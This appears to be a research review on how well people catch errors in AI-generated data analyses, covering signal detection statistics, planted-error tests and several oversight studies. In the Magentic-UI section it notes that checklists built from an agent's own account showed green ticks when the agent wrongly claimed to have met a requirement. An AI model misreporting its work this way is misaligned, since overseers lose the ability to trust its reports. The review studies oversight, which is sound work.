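Gan and Gan calculate how precisely a test measures d' for a group that catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases. With 100 wrong and 100 clean cases, the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is about 0.25. An estimate of 1.65 would be compatible with true values from about 1.15 to 2.15. With 400 clean cases instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16. By the same approximation, 400 wrong cases and 100 clean ones would reduce it only to about 0.22.

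The clean cases matter more here because false alarms are rare. This group raises five false alarms in 100 clean cases. A sixth would lower d' by 0.09, while one more catch would raise it by only 0.025. A tester who adds correct analyses to make the share of wrong ones look realistic therefore also gets a more precise result.

A test of this size would show whether a group is far short of a 90% target, but Gan and Gan point out that it can't detect a modest loss of skill between one test and the next. In their illustration, d' falls from 1.65 to about 1.53 over one period, a drop of less than half the standard error. Small differences between people are just as hard to detect. If the strict and lenient reviewers each judged 100 wrong and 100 clean analyses, the difference of 0.08 between their d' values would have a standard error of about 0.29. The difference of 0.80 between their criteria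 would have a standard error of about 0.14, so the test would reliably show that one reviewer objects more readily, but not which is more skilled.

One reviewer would need more than four working days to check 200 analyses at ten minutes each, so most testers will have to give each reviewer fewer analyses and combine the results.

### Some analyses are harder than others

Suppose 40 reviewers each judge the same ten faulty analyses and flag 60% of them. If the 400 verdicts were independent, the standard error of the catch rate would be about 2.4 percentage points. If instead everyone catches the same six errors and misses the other four, the standard error is about 15 points. The verdicts then cover only ten errors, and another ten of the same kind could easily include four or eight that everyone catches. Recruiting 400 more reviewers would not reduce the standard error.

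The analyses in a planted-error test are a sample, just as the reviewers are. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes the substantial biases that result when researchers ignore variation among either the people or the materials in an experiment. It recommends mixed models, which estimate both kinds of variation at once. Such a model lets reviewers differ in skill and analyses differ in difficulty, so its uncertainty estimates apply to new analyses as well as new reviewers.

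Chen and colleagues had 4,551 verdicts but only 19 tasks, so they treated the task as the unit when calculating uncertainty. They also repeated the analysis leaving out each task in turn. In these repeats, each step up in the detail of the account multiplied the odds of wrongly rejecting a correct recommendation by between 1.40 and 1.49, so no single task had produced the result.

Uneven difficulty also distorts d'. For example, a reviewer might raise false alarms on 10% of correct analyses and catch 95% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones. The d' is then 2.93 for easy errors and 0.61 for hard ones, an average of 1.77. If the two kinds are equally common and the tester pools them, the catch rate is 60% and d' is 1.53. Adding more analyses with the same mixture would not remove this difference. The tester can avoid it by fitting a model that includes difficulty, or at least by reporting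 each kind of error separately.

Statistical methods can't make a badly chosen set of errors representative. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, notes that advice on this subject has favoured using many materials and largely neglected how to choose them. If a tester deletes the date filter from twenty queries, the results will mainly show how well people catch missing date filters, not other errors.

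### From suspicion to refusal

"Caught" can mean several things. A reviewer who sees the shop's total of 550, which counts one order twice, might give only part of the right response.

| Outcome | In the shop example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting | "550 looks too high" | A verdict on the faulty and correct versions |
| Locating | Marks the line with the join | Share who mark that line, compared with guessing |
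| Explaining | "Orders with two payments count twice" | A judge compares the comment with the planted error |
| Repairing | Rewrites the query so that it returns 350 | Run the new query, then run it on other data |
| Refusing to act | Doesn't hire the packer | Compare with decisions after the correct version |

A test that records only verdicts will count a catch even if the reviewer rejected the query for a bad reason, such as inconsistent capital letters. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether the models had named the criterion that the recommendation broke, and they had in 98.1% of their correct rejections. Repairs need checking too. A fix such as `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)` gives the right total for the shop's data but would fail if two orders had the same value, so the tester should run the repaired query on data that includes such orders.

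The outcomes do not always come in this order. A manager can sensibly refuse to act on a total that looks wrong without knowing why, and another can find the duplicated order but still hire the packer because someone is off sick. Some managers who see the correct total will also do nothing, so refusals need clean controls as much as verdicts do. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as Langer, Lazar and Baum describe it, treats interpreting an output and deciding not to use it as separate abilities.

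In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recorded both whether experts doubted an AI judge's scores and whether they revised their own. They built the judge to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities by themselves. The experts then saw the judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. Dong and colleagues had moved some of the judge's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. After discarding alterations that the experts could not have verified from the videos, they compared the remaining 26 planted errors with 80 unaltered scores within one point of a reference score.

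If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. Those rates give a d' of about 1.13 and a criterion of about 0.72, so the experts could partly tell planted errors from correct scores but tended not to flag. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Dong and colleagues also used all five points of the agreement scale to calculate an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.77. This is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score, and guessing would give 0.5.

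The experts revised only 21% of their 312 ratings where the judge's score was a planted error, and 17% of the 960 where it was correct. This low revision rate doesn't show a failure to act, because an expert who has already scored the video and thinks the judge is wrong has no reason to revise, though Dong and colleagues take it as evidence that people often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. The direction of the revisions is more informative. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the planted score and away from the reference, which comes to about 11 of the 312 ratings. Many experts evidently failed to object to a wrong score but didn't adopt it either. A manager who asks an AI system for a sales figure usually has no earlier figure to fall back on, so an error they miss is more likely to affect the decision.

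The study's reference scores are a weak point because one researcher set them after reading the experts' first ratings and the judge's comments, and the experts had agreed only moderately among themselves. Using the experts' average would also have problems. In a video on cell division, all 12 experts accepted the narrator's explanation, but the judge correctly objected that it put DNA replication in the wrong phase. The AUC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 under five different ways of setting the reference, so the main result doesn't depend on that choice, but it comes from only 26 errors in 12 videos.

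### Estimating the errors nobody found

Software testers' method for estimating remaining faults also works for reviewers. Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors (60%) and 9 natural errors that a second person confirms. If they caught natural errors at the same rate, there were 15 in all, and 6 remain.

The method comes from counting animals. Biologists mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a report that the Polytechnic Institute of New York wrote for the US Air Force in 1977, credits Harlan Mills with suggesting the method for computer programs. The report also describes a version without planted errors, in which two people check the same work separately and the overlap between their lists takes the place of the marks. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated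 total is 12 × 10 / 8, which is again 15.

These estimates are rough because the numbers are small. Reviewers found 12 of 20 planted errors, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%, which puts the number of natural errors between 11 and 25. This range would be wider if it also allowed for chance in how many natural errors the reviewers found.

The larger uncertainty comes from assuming, as in software testing, that reviewers catch planted and natural errors equally often. If they catch natural errors half as often as planted ones, their rate for natural errors is 30%, so the 9 they found imply 30 in all, and 21 remain instead of 6. The 1977 report starts by assuming that all errors are equally easy to find, but calls it "rash" to suppose that the process basically works. According to the report, if some errors are hard for everyone to find, the estimate will be too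 low, because in practice it counts only the easier ones. With two checkers, the estimate can also be too high, because their lists overlap less if they have different habits and look in different places.

Yip (1995), in *Estimating the Number of Errors In a System Using a Martingale Approach*, used a method that lets natural and planted errors be found at different rates. The method needs the ratio of those rates as an input, which cannot be estimated from the test data. Yip simulated systems with 400 natural and 50 planted errors, where testers found the natural ones half as fast, and gave the method the correct ratio. When testing stopped after half the planted errors had been found, the estimates averaged about 404 but had a standard deviation of 73, so a single estimate could be far off even with the correct ratio.

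Sorting errors by type reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the 20 planted errors were 10 added joins, of which the reviewers caught 9, and 10 missing filters, of which they caught 3. If they also found 3 added joins and 6 missing filters among the natural errors, the estimated totals are 3.3 added joins and 20 missing filters, or about 23 errors instead of 15. This still assumes that a planted missing filter is as easy to spot as one the AI system left out. To check this, the organisation would need to audit a sample of the analyses that the reviewers had passed.

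## How often have people caught errors in AI-generated analyses?

In two small studies by one research group, people had to mark each answer in a mixed set as right or wrong, and they caught about half of the wrong ones. Figures from other studies range from under 1% to almost 90%, but those studies measured different things, such as how many people mentioned one particular flaw or how many of 36 errors one person could list in an hour.

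In six papers published between 2023 and 2026, researchers asked people to check or repair an AI system's work. Five used natural errors, and the sixth planted errors in a research report. The papers differ most in whether people had to produce a verdict, a corrected result or a list of flaws.

### Judging an answer right or wrong

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 employees of a large software company check analyses by Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that wrote and ran its own code. All had experience with data analysis, but 13 could write simple programs at best. Gu and colleagues gave the tool questions written by data scientists and picked ten of its answers, eight wrong and two correct. They left the tool's code and explanations unchanged and added tables showing the data after each step.

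The participants had to imagine that an intern had used an AI tool and wasn't sure of the result. A practice task contained an error so that they would watch for mistakes. Each person then checked one to four analyses while thinking aloud, in a session of about an hour, and received a $30 gift card. In total, they completed 52 reviews, 39 of wrong analyses and 13 of correct ones.

One question was how many items bought in November had been returned. The tool added up the units returned instead of counting the different products. One participant went through the original data by hand but relied on the tool's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, so the check wasn't independent. The result matched, and the participant accepted the wrong answer. Others caught errors using knowledge unrelated to code. One of them noticed that a list of the most profitable Bollywood films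 included *Jurassic World*, which isn't a Bollywood film.

In 41 of the 52 reviews, the participant began by following the tool's steps, and often turned to the data only after something seemed wrong. Reviewers who work in this order can miss errors, because a step that counts units looks sensible until they remember that the question was about products.

Gu and colleagues wanted to describe how people check analyses rather than score their performance, but their counts give a rough upper limit on the catch rate. Participants noticed a possible problem in 34 of the 52 reviews. At least four of those were reviews of correct analyses, so participants noticed something in at most 30 of the 39 reviews of wrong analyses, or 77%. The true catch rate was probably lower, because noticing a possible problem doesn't always lead to a rejection. One participant doubted a table of flights that was in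 fact wrong, but compared it with the tool's explanation and code and decided that it looked more or less right.

The conditions also favoured careful checking, because participants could take their time, could ask the researchers what the data meant, and had someone watching them. The 2024 version of Code Interpreter is now out of date, though people can still misread a question in the same way the tool did.

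Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, came closer to measuring a catch rate. They had people check answers from Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser and runs code. A typical question was how much a family with two children would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets for four visits a year. Answering it requires looking up several figures and doing a small calculation, so checking the answer resembles checking a short data report. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

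In the second study, participants imagined that they had set the agent a task earlier and had come back to find it finished. They judged whether each answer was correct by choosing "yes", "no" or "insufficient information". Six of the nine answers were wrong, and the agent had made the mistakes itself. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed the agent's work in three ways: a flowchart of its steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

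Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. For the correct answers, they did so 92%, 83% and 100% of the time. Across the three layouts, they were right in 36 of 69 judgments on wrong answers and 33 of 36 on correct ones. It's less clear that the checklist was better than the flowchart, because each layout had its own three questions and the flowchart's may have been harder.

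Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart showed little besides the process, and an agent can plan sensible steps and still read the wrong number off a page. But participants also disliked not seeing the process. With the checklist, they went back to the agent's full record more often than with the other layouts.

The third study had a cleaner design. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, by an agent running on GPT-5. They saw four answers in the agent's ordinary display and four in a new interface that linked a checklist to the full record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues balanced the two displays across the questions. Participants could use the web freely, with a reminder after five minutes. The published percentages and averages imply these counts:

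| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence after accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface, but only because participants made two fewer false alarms. They caught as many wrong answers as before. With the usual correction for perfect scores, d' rises from 1.38 to 2.15, which looks like a big improvement in skill but comes from those two verdicts.

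The confidence ratings may matter more to an organisation than the small gain in accuracy. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a correct one. A manager could have used that difference, for example by sending low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface the difference disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks on the checklist were the cause. They had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick. Each average is based on only 11 acceptances of wrong answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

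Across both displays, participants rejected 26 of 48 wrong answers, or 54%. But they judged only four different wrong answers, and a different four could easily have given 35% or 75%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also preferred questions that nobody could check from a single screenshot, which makes the errors harder to find than those in a random sample. But several participants had time to redo the task themselves, and some said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

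### Repairing the result

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2023), Ning, Tian and colleagues studied how people find and fix mistakes in queries written by the text-to-SQL models of the time. They collected 2,650 wrong queries from four models and sorted them by type. Then 26 people tried three aids: a step-by-step explanation of the query, a diagram of it, and a chatbot that asked the user questions. Ning and colleagues concluded that the aids had only a limited effect on speed and accuracy.

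Ipeirotis and Zheng add, in their review of earlier work, that people who edited the SQL directly without an aid did about as well as those with one, and that the chatbot often introduced new errors. They also say that Ning and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit mainly to the difficulty of the errors, which came from strong models, while earlier tests of such aids had used simple ones.

A different tool, SQLucid, did better in another experiment that Ipeirotis and Zheng describe. It explains the query in ordinary language, uses highlighting to link the question to the query, and lets users edit the query through the explanation. The 30 participants completed 85% of the tasks correctly with SQLucid, 67% with a step-by-step tool and 56% with a chatbot. Their average confidence was 6.4, 5.3 and 3.8 out of 7, respectively. Confidence rose with accuracy in this experiment, whereas in the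 third Magentic-UI study people became more confident without catching more errors. One possible reason is that SQLucid's users could test their understanding by changing the query and seeing what happened.

People can notice a mistake but fail to fix it, so the share of successful repairs understates how many mistakes they noticed. But participants asked to repair queries already expect to find something wrong, which makes mistakes easier to notice than in ordinary work, where an analyst first has to suspect that there is one.

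In the first Magentic-UI study, some people noticed errors but did not correct them. Twelve people ran the agent on three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question, ten ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right total. Another participant asked the agent for every tuna starter on a recipe site, noticed that it had returned five of the six, and said that was "probably good enough". A tester who looked only at the final list would wrongly count this as an error the participant had missed.

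Ipeirotis and Zheng's own experiment measured only whether people's final answers were right. The ten people who used SQL-LLM got 46% of their 120 answers right, and the ten who wrote their own SQL got 64% right. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), so the result is only suggestive. Excluding one session in which the system kept timing out reduces the gap to 14 points.

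SQL-LLM's users also took 31% less time per question, so both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with SQL-LLM and 4.2 without. Either rate might satisfy an employer who could recognise the correct answers, but a manager who acted on every answer from the SQL-LLM group would act on a wrong one more than half the time.

We can't tell from the 46% figure whether users checked the queries badly, because the logs didn't keep the model's first drafts. Suppose users never spoiled a correct draft. If 40% of the drafts were right, users would have had to repair only one in ten of the wrong ones to reach 46%. If only 20% were right, they would have had to repair about a third, which would make them much better checkers with the same final score. If users sometimes broke correct drafts, even more combinations of draft accuracy and repair rate could produce 46%.

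Planted errors would remove this uncertainty but make the test less realistic, since users would no longer ask the questions. In this experiment, people who wrote their own SQL explored the tables first, while SQL-LLM's users left much of that to the model and concentrated on checking what it wrote. A reviewer who hasn't looked at the tables is less likely to notice that a column's meaning differs from the one used in the analysis, whether the error is planted or natural.

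### Listing the flaws

Many managers never see the code behind an analysis. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether such people can find problems in a written account of an analysis. They used an online panel to recruit people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least once a month. None had professional programming or data science experience. Ten took part in the first survey and 18 in the second.

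Everyone checked AI-generated analyses for the same eight tasks, based on 27 weeks of marketing and sales data from a fictional TV company. A Llama 3.1 model from Meta wrote and ran the code, then explained its methods and results. Virk and Liu corrected the explanations where they didn't match the code, but left the weaknesses in the analyses. The errors were therefore made by the model rather than planted, and every task had at least one.

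Virk and Liu took several steps to make participants suspicious. A highlighted note beside each task said that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it. The base pay was $8, and the three best performers received another $6. Everyone got the same warning and the same offer, so the surveys can't show whether either helped, but these steps make inattention a less likely explanation for the missed errors.

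The results were poor all the same. Participants found no flaw consistently, only one person mentioned many of the flaws that came up, and some serious ones escaped everybody. Four examples from the first survey show the range:

| What the AI had to do | Flaw in its analysis | Who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tried only $1,000 | 5 of 10 people |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignored the time of year | A minority |
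| Add factors that help predict sales | Left out useful ones | Nobody |
| Choose advertising and other settings to maximise sales | Never went beyond past levels | Nobody |

Three of these are omissions. The participants knew about holidays and advertising from their jobs, so they could have found at least some of these gaps without technical training. Virk and Liu also noticed that people objected more often to something the AI had said than to something it had left out. People without data science training also criticised technical steps, and about 72% of the flaws they named had some technical content.

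Some of the flaws are open to dispute, however. In the last example, the AI's instruction was to stay "within reasonable ranges", and keeping to levels the company had used before is a defensible reading of that. Another listed flaw was that the report gave its prediction error as a very large number that a manager couldn't interpret. A participant may have noticed this but not thought it worth mentioning.

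A false-alarm rate also can't be calculated, because no task had a sound analysis. At least some objections were mistaken. For example, a real-estate manager wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing than for training, which would normally leave the model with too little data to learn from.

The second survey tested whether a clearer layout would help. Virk and Liu had the AI produce new analyses for the same tasks and divided each explanation into numbered steps. Each participant saw eight tasks, and for four of them the explanation also listed two other methods the AI could have used at each step. Nine people judged each task in each format.

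The numbered steps made a substantial difference for only one flaw, the price range. Eight of nine people who saw only the steps mentioned it, compared with four of nine who saw the steps and the other methods, and five of ten in the first survey. With so few people, chance would produce a gap this large between the second survey's two formats about one time in eight, even if they worked equally well. Virk and Liu also singled out this flaw after looking at many, which makes a chance result more likely.

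Neither format consistently led participants to find more problems in total. They found more when shown only the steps in three tasks, and more when shown the added methods in four. Two people complained that the added methods were too technical. Virk and Liu think the extra material might still make readers think harder, since the additional flaws people found often had nothing to do with the methods listed. They rightly call this early evidence.

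In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors to test whether an AI assistant helps people find mistakes. The assistant, called the audit agent, is part of DiscoveryAgent, an AI system that carries out research projects over many rounds and records every step. The audit agent answers a scientist's questions about the record and the code.

Queen and colleagues started with a project in which the system had learned to predict how mutations change how proteins work. An AI tool turned the project into something like an academic paper. AI models then proposed 75 false statements that would misrepresent the code or the results, and graded them by difficulty. The researchers removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those nobody could reasonably find in the time allowed, such as tiny changes to a number. An AI model wrote the remaining 36 into the paper.

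Eight people took part, split at random into two groups of four. One group had the paper and the code, and could search the code for keywords but not use AI tools. The other group also had the project's records and the audit agent. Everyone had an hour to list errors as if reviewing a paper for a conference, giving the location and an explanation for each. An AI model matched each reviewer's findings to the 36 planted errors five times, and gave the same result every time for 53 of the 54 findings. The researchers settled the doubtful cases by hand.

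| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings reported, in total | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer, out of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |

On average, people without the audit agent found 0.7% of the errors and people with it found 9.7%. Queen and colleagues describe this as a 14-fold improvement. That ratio is unstable because the group without the agent found only one error in total. If they had found two, the improvement would have been sevenfold. The gap between the groups is still large enough that the agent probably helped.

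It is harder to say what caused the difference. The second group had the audit agent and the records, while the first was barred from using any AI tools. A working researcher in 2026 would probably have put the paper and the code into some AI system, so a fairer comparison would give one group an ordinary AI assistant and the other the audit agent. Nobody tested the audit agent on this paper without a person, so it is also unknown how much the human reviewers contributed. In one session, the reviewer clearly helped. The agent claimed to have found a statistical inconsistency, then withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure.

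The 39 findings that matched no planted error are also hard to interpret, because they could be false alarms or natural errors in a paper that an AI system had written about its own work. Queen and colleagues had no version of the paper without planted errors, so they couldn't check how many complaints it would attract. Reviewers got no credit for finding a real flaw in the research that hadn't been planted.

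A second experiment by Queen and colleagues, with AI models as the auditors, suggests that the material a reviewer starts with matters. They took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars, falsified 25 of them, and asked an AI auditor to judge each claim. They scored it with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that is high only if the auditor finds most of the false claims and rarely flags a true one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the project's records and 0.268 with the report alone. The auditor had a numbered list of claims to judge, while the human reviewers had to decide which sentences in a long paper to check. A human reviewer might also do better with such a list, though Queen and colleagues didn't try this.

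### Which of these numbers can be compared

| Study | People | What they checked | Errors | Correct work included? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | 26 | SQL queries, to repair | Natural | Repair task, built around wrong queries | Three aids brought little benefit |
| Gu and colleagues | 22 | Analyses with code, data and explanation | Natural | Yes, 13 of 52 reviews | At most 30 of 39 wrong analyses caught |
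| Virk and Liu, first survey | 10 | Explanations without code | Natural | No | 5 of 10 people named the price-range flaw |
| Virk and Liu, second survey | 18 | Explanations without code | Natural | No | 8 of 9 or 4 of 9 named it, depending on format |
| Ipeirotis and Zheng | 10 with AI, 10 without | Their own queries, with or without an AI draft | Natural | Unknown, drafts not kept | 46% and 64% of final answers right |
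| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | 12 | An agent's answers | Natural | Yes, about a third | 36 of 69 wrong answers judged correctly |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | An agent's answers | Natural | Yes, half | 26 of 48 wrong answers rejected |
| Queen and colleagues | 4 with audit agent, 4 without | A research paper and its code | 36 planted | No | 3.50 and 0.25 errors found per person |

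The safest comparisons are between groups in the same study. The two displays in the third Magentic-UI study were tested with the same questions and similar reviewers, so it's reasonable to say that the new one didn't help people catch errors, at least not by much. The comparison between Queen and colleagues' groups is also sound as a test of the whole package of records, audit agent and permission to use AI.

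The second and third Magentic-UI studies are the easiest to compare, because both asked for a verdict on each answer and both included correct answers. Their catch rates were 52% and 54%. The closest result with planted errors is the 44% for the teaching experts in *EduPanel*. All three rates are near one half, which gives some support for a rule of thumb, but the agreement could be a coincidence, because easier or harder errors would have changed any of them.

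In Virk and Liu's second survey, eight out of nine people mentioned one fairly obvious flaw. This rate isn't comparable with the other results, since it covers only that flaw and Virk and Liu reported it because it stood out. Ipeirotis and Zheng's 46% isn't comparable either, since it is the share of final answers that were right, including those where the model had been right from the start.

Queen and colleagues' 0.7% is the most alarming figure and the easiest to misuse. Their reviewers had an hour to find 36 errors, or 100 seconds per error even if they had known where to look. By comparison, participants in the third Magentic-UI study spent almost four minutes on a single answer. Reviewers who run out of time before reaching a claim haven't judged it to be correct, and a list of their findings doesn't show which claims they looked at.

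## How does the share of wrong analyses change what reviewers catch?

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are just as good at telling wrong work from correct work. Participants in the last two Magentic-UI studies caught about half of the wrong answers, and half or two thirds of the answers they saw were wrong. An organisation would probably stop using an AI system that was wrong that often. If only one analysis in twenty were wrong, the same people would probably catch fewer than half of the errors.

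None of the studies of AI-generated analyses described so far compared two different shares of wrong analyses. Most of the evidence comes from people looking for weapons, tumours or abnormal blood cells, so it applies to data analysis only by analogy.

### Rare targets in visual search

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied people searching pictures for a target, as an airport screener searches an X-ray for a knife. Laboratory researchers usually put a target in at least half of the pictures, but real screeners rarely see one. When targets were rare, people missed so many that Wolfe and colleagues called their performance "disturbingly inaccurate". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Psychologists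 call this the prevalence effect.

According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, the rarity of targets can change how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target (the criterion in signal detection theory) and how long the person looks before giving up. Eye-movement studies support the second effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare.

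Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a low share of targets (usually 2% to 5%) and a share near 50%. The criterion was an average of 1.8 standard deviations higher at the low share, a very large effect. Sensitivity (d'), the ability to tell targets from other things, didn't change reliably. Professional radiologists and airport screeners showed about the same shift as novices. The size of the shift is less certain, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals reject weak results, and because more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for inclusion.

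*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices did not miss more targets when targets were rare, possibly because the task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, reduced misses by letting people correct their last answer, and found that many had seen the target but responded too quickly. The same option might help a reviewer who clicks "approve" out of habit, but it would not help one who never considered whether the query should exclude cancelled orders.

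In the most realistic test, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

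| | Ordinary work, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d' | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The radiologists needed more evidence before flagging a possible cancer in the clinic than in the laboratory. Their d' also looks lower in the clinic, but with only 50 cancers the difference could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to a careful reader.

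The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting for the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this would, if anything, have made them more careful in the clinic, where they missed more cancers. That is plausible, but they might instead have concentrated harder in the laboratory because they knew they were being tested.

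### How much evidence a reviewer should need

When errors are rare, it can be sensible for reviewers to require stronger evidence before objecting (a higher criterion). If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, a reviewer should object whenever an analysis is more likely to be wrong than correct, given everything they have seen. The rarer errors are, the stronger the evidence needed to reach that point.

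Two things determine those odds. One is the base rate p, since before anyone looks at the analysis the odds that it is wrong are p/(1 − p). The other is the evidence. If x is its strength, measured from the midpoint between the bell curves for correct and wrong analyses, it multiplies the odds by e^(d'x). The reviewer should object when

p/(1 − p) × e^(d'x) > 1

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best criterion:

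c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d'

At a base rate of 50% the logarithm is zero, so the threshold lies at the midpoint. As errors become rarer, c rises. For a reviewer with a d' of 2, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Best criterion | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 1.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

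The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, so a catch rate means little unless the tester also reports the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, the reviewer makes the fewest total mistakes by using a threshold that misses about two thirds of the errors. In 1,000 analyses, 50 are wrong, and this reviewer misses 34 and wrongly flags 6, for a total of 40 mistakes. A reviewer who kept the threshold that is best at 50% would miss only 8 errors but flag about 150 correct analyses. Approving everything would lead to 50 mistakes, so even a good reviewer reduces the total by only ten.

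Less skilled reviewers' catch rates should fall even further as wrong analyses become rarer. At a d' of 1.4, about what participants achieved with the ordinary display in the third Magentic-UI study, the optimal catch rate is 76% when half the analyses are wrong and 8% when one in twenty is.

Misses usually do more harm than false alarms, which lowers the best threshold for flagging an error. If a miss is m times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold is (ln((1 − p)/p) − ln m)/d'. At a 5% base rate and a d' of 2, a reviewer should catch 63% of errors if a miss is five times as harmful. If a miss is nineteen times as harmful, the best threshold is back at the midpoint and the reviewer should catch 84%.

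The formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. If a missed cancer and an unnecessary second look were equally bad, a radiologist with the laboratory d' of 1.79 should catch only about 5% of cancers at a 1% base rate. The radiologists in the clinic caught 70%, presumably because they thought a missed cancer was much worse. Reviewers also don't know the base rate or their own d', so they have to act on an impression of how often the AI system is wrong.

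### How reviewers form that impression

One source of complacency is a machine's record of reliability, which leads people to monitor it less. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of how people oversee AI agents, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to 1993 work on automation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. They heard much the same in interviews with 12 regular users of AI tools, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

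Complacency could lower catch rates more than a raised criterion does. A person searching an X-ray has all the evidence in front of them, but a person checking a query may have to open the payments table or run a second query to get any. A reviewer who stops making these checks has less evidence, so their d' falls too. The catch rates in the table above assume a constant d', so they may be too high for data analysis at low base rates.

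One experiment suggests that an AI tool's error rate affects people's willingness to use it, but not strongly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, assigned at random, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

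If the tool kept failing as often as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. Participants bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures, so their bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about doing this well may explain part of the gap between bids and value.

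Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. The average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clear only among people who rarely read about AI, and only after five failures. These bids measure reliance, so they don't show whether anyone would have noticed a wrong diagram. They suggest that a tester can't change reviewers' expectations much just by planting silly-looking errors.

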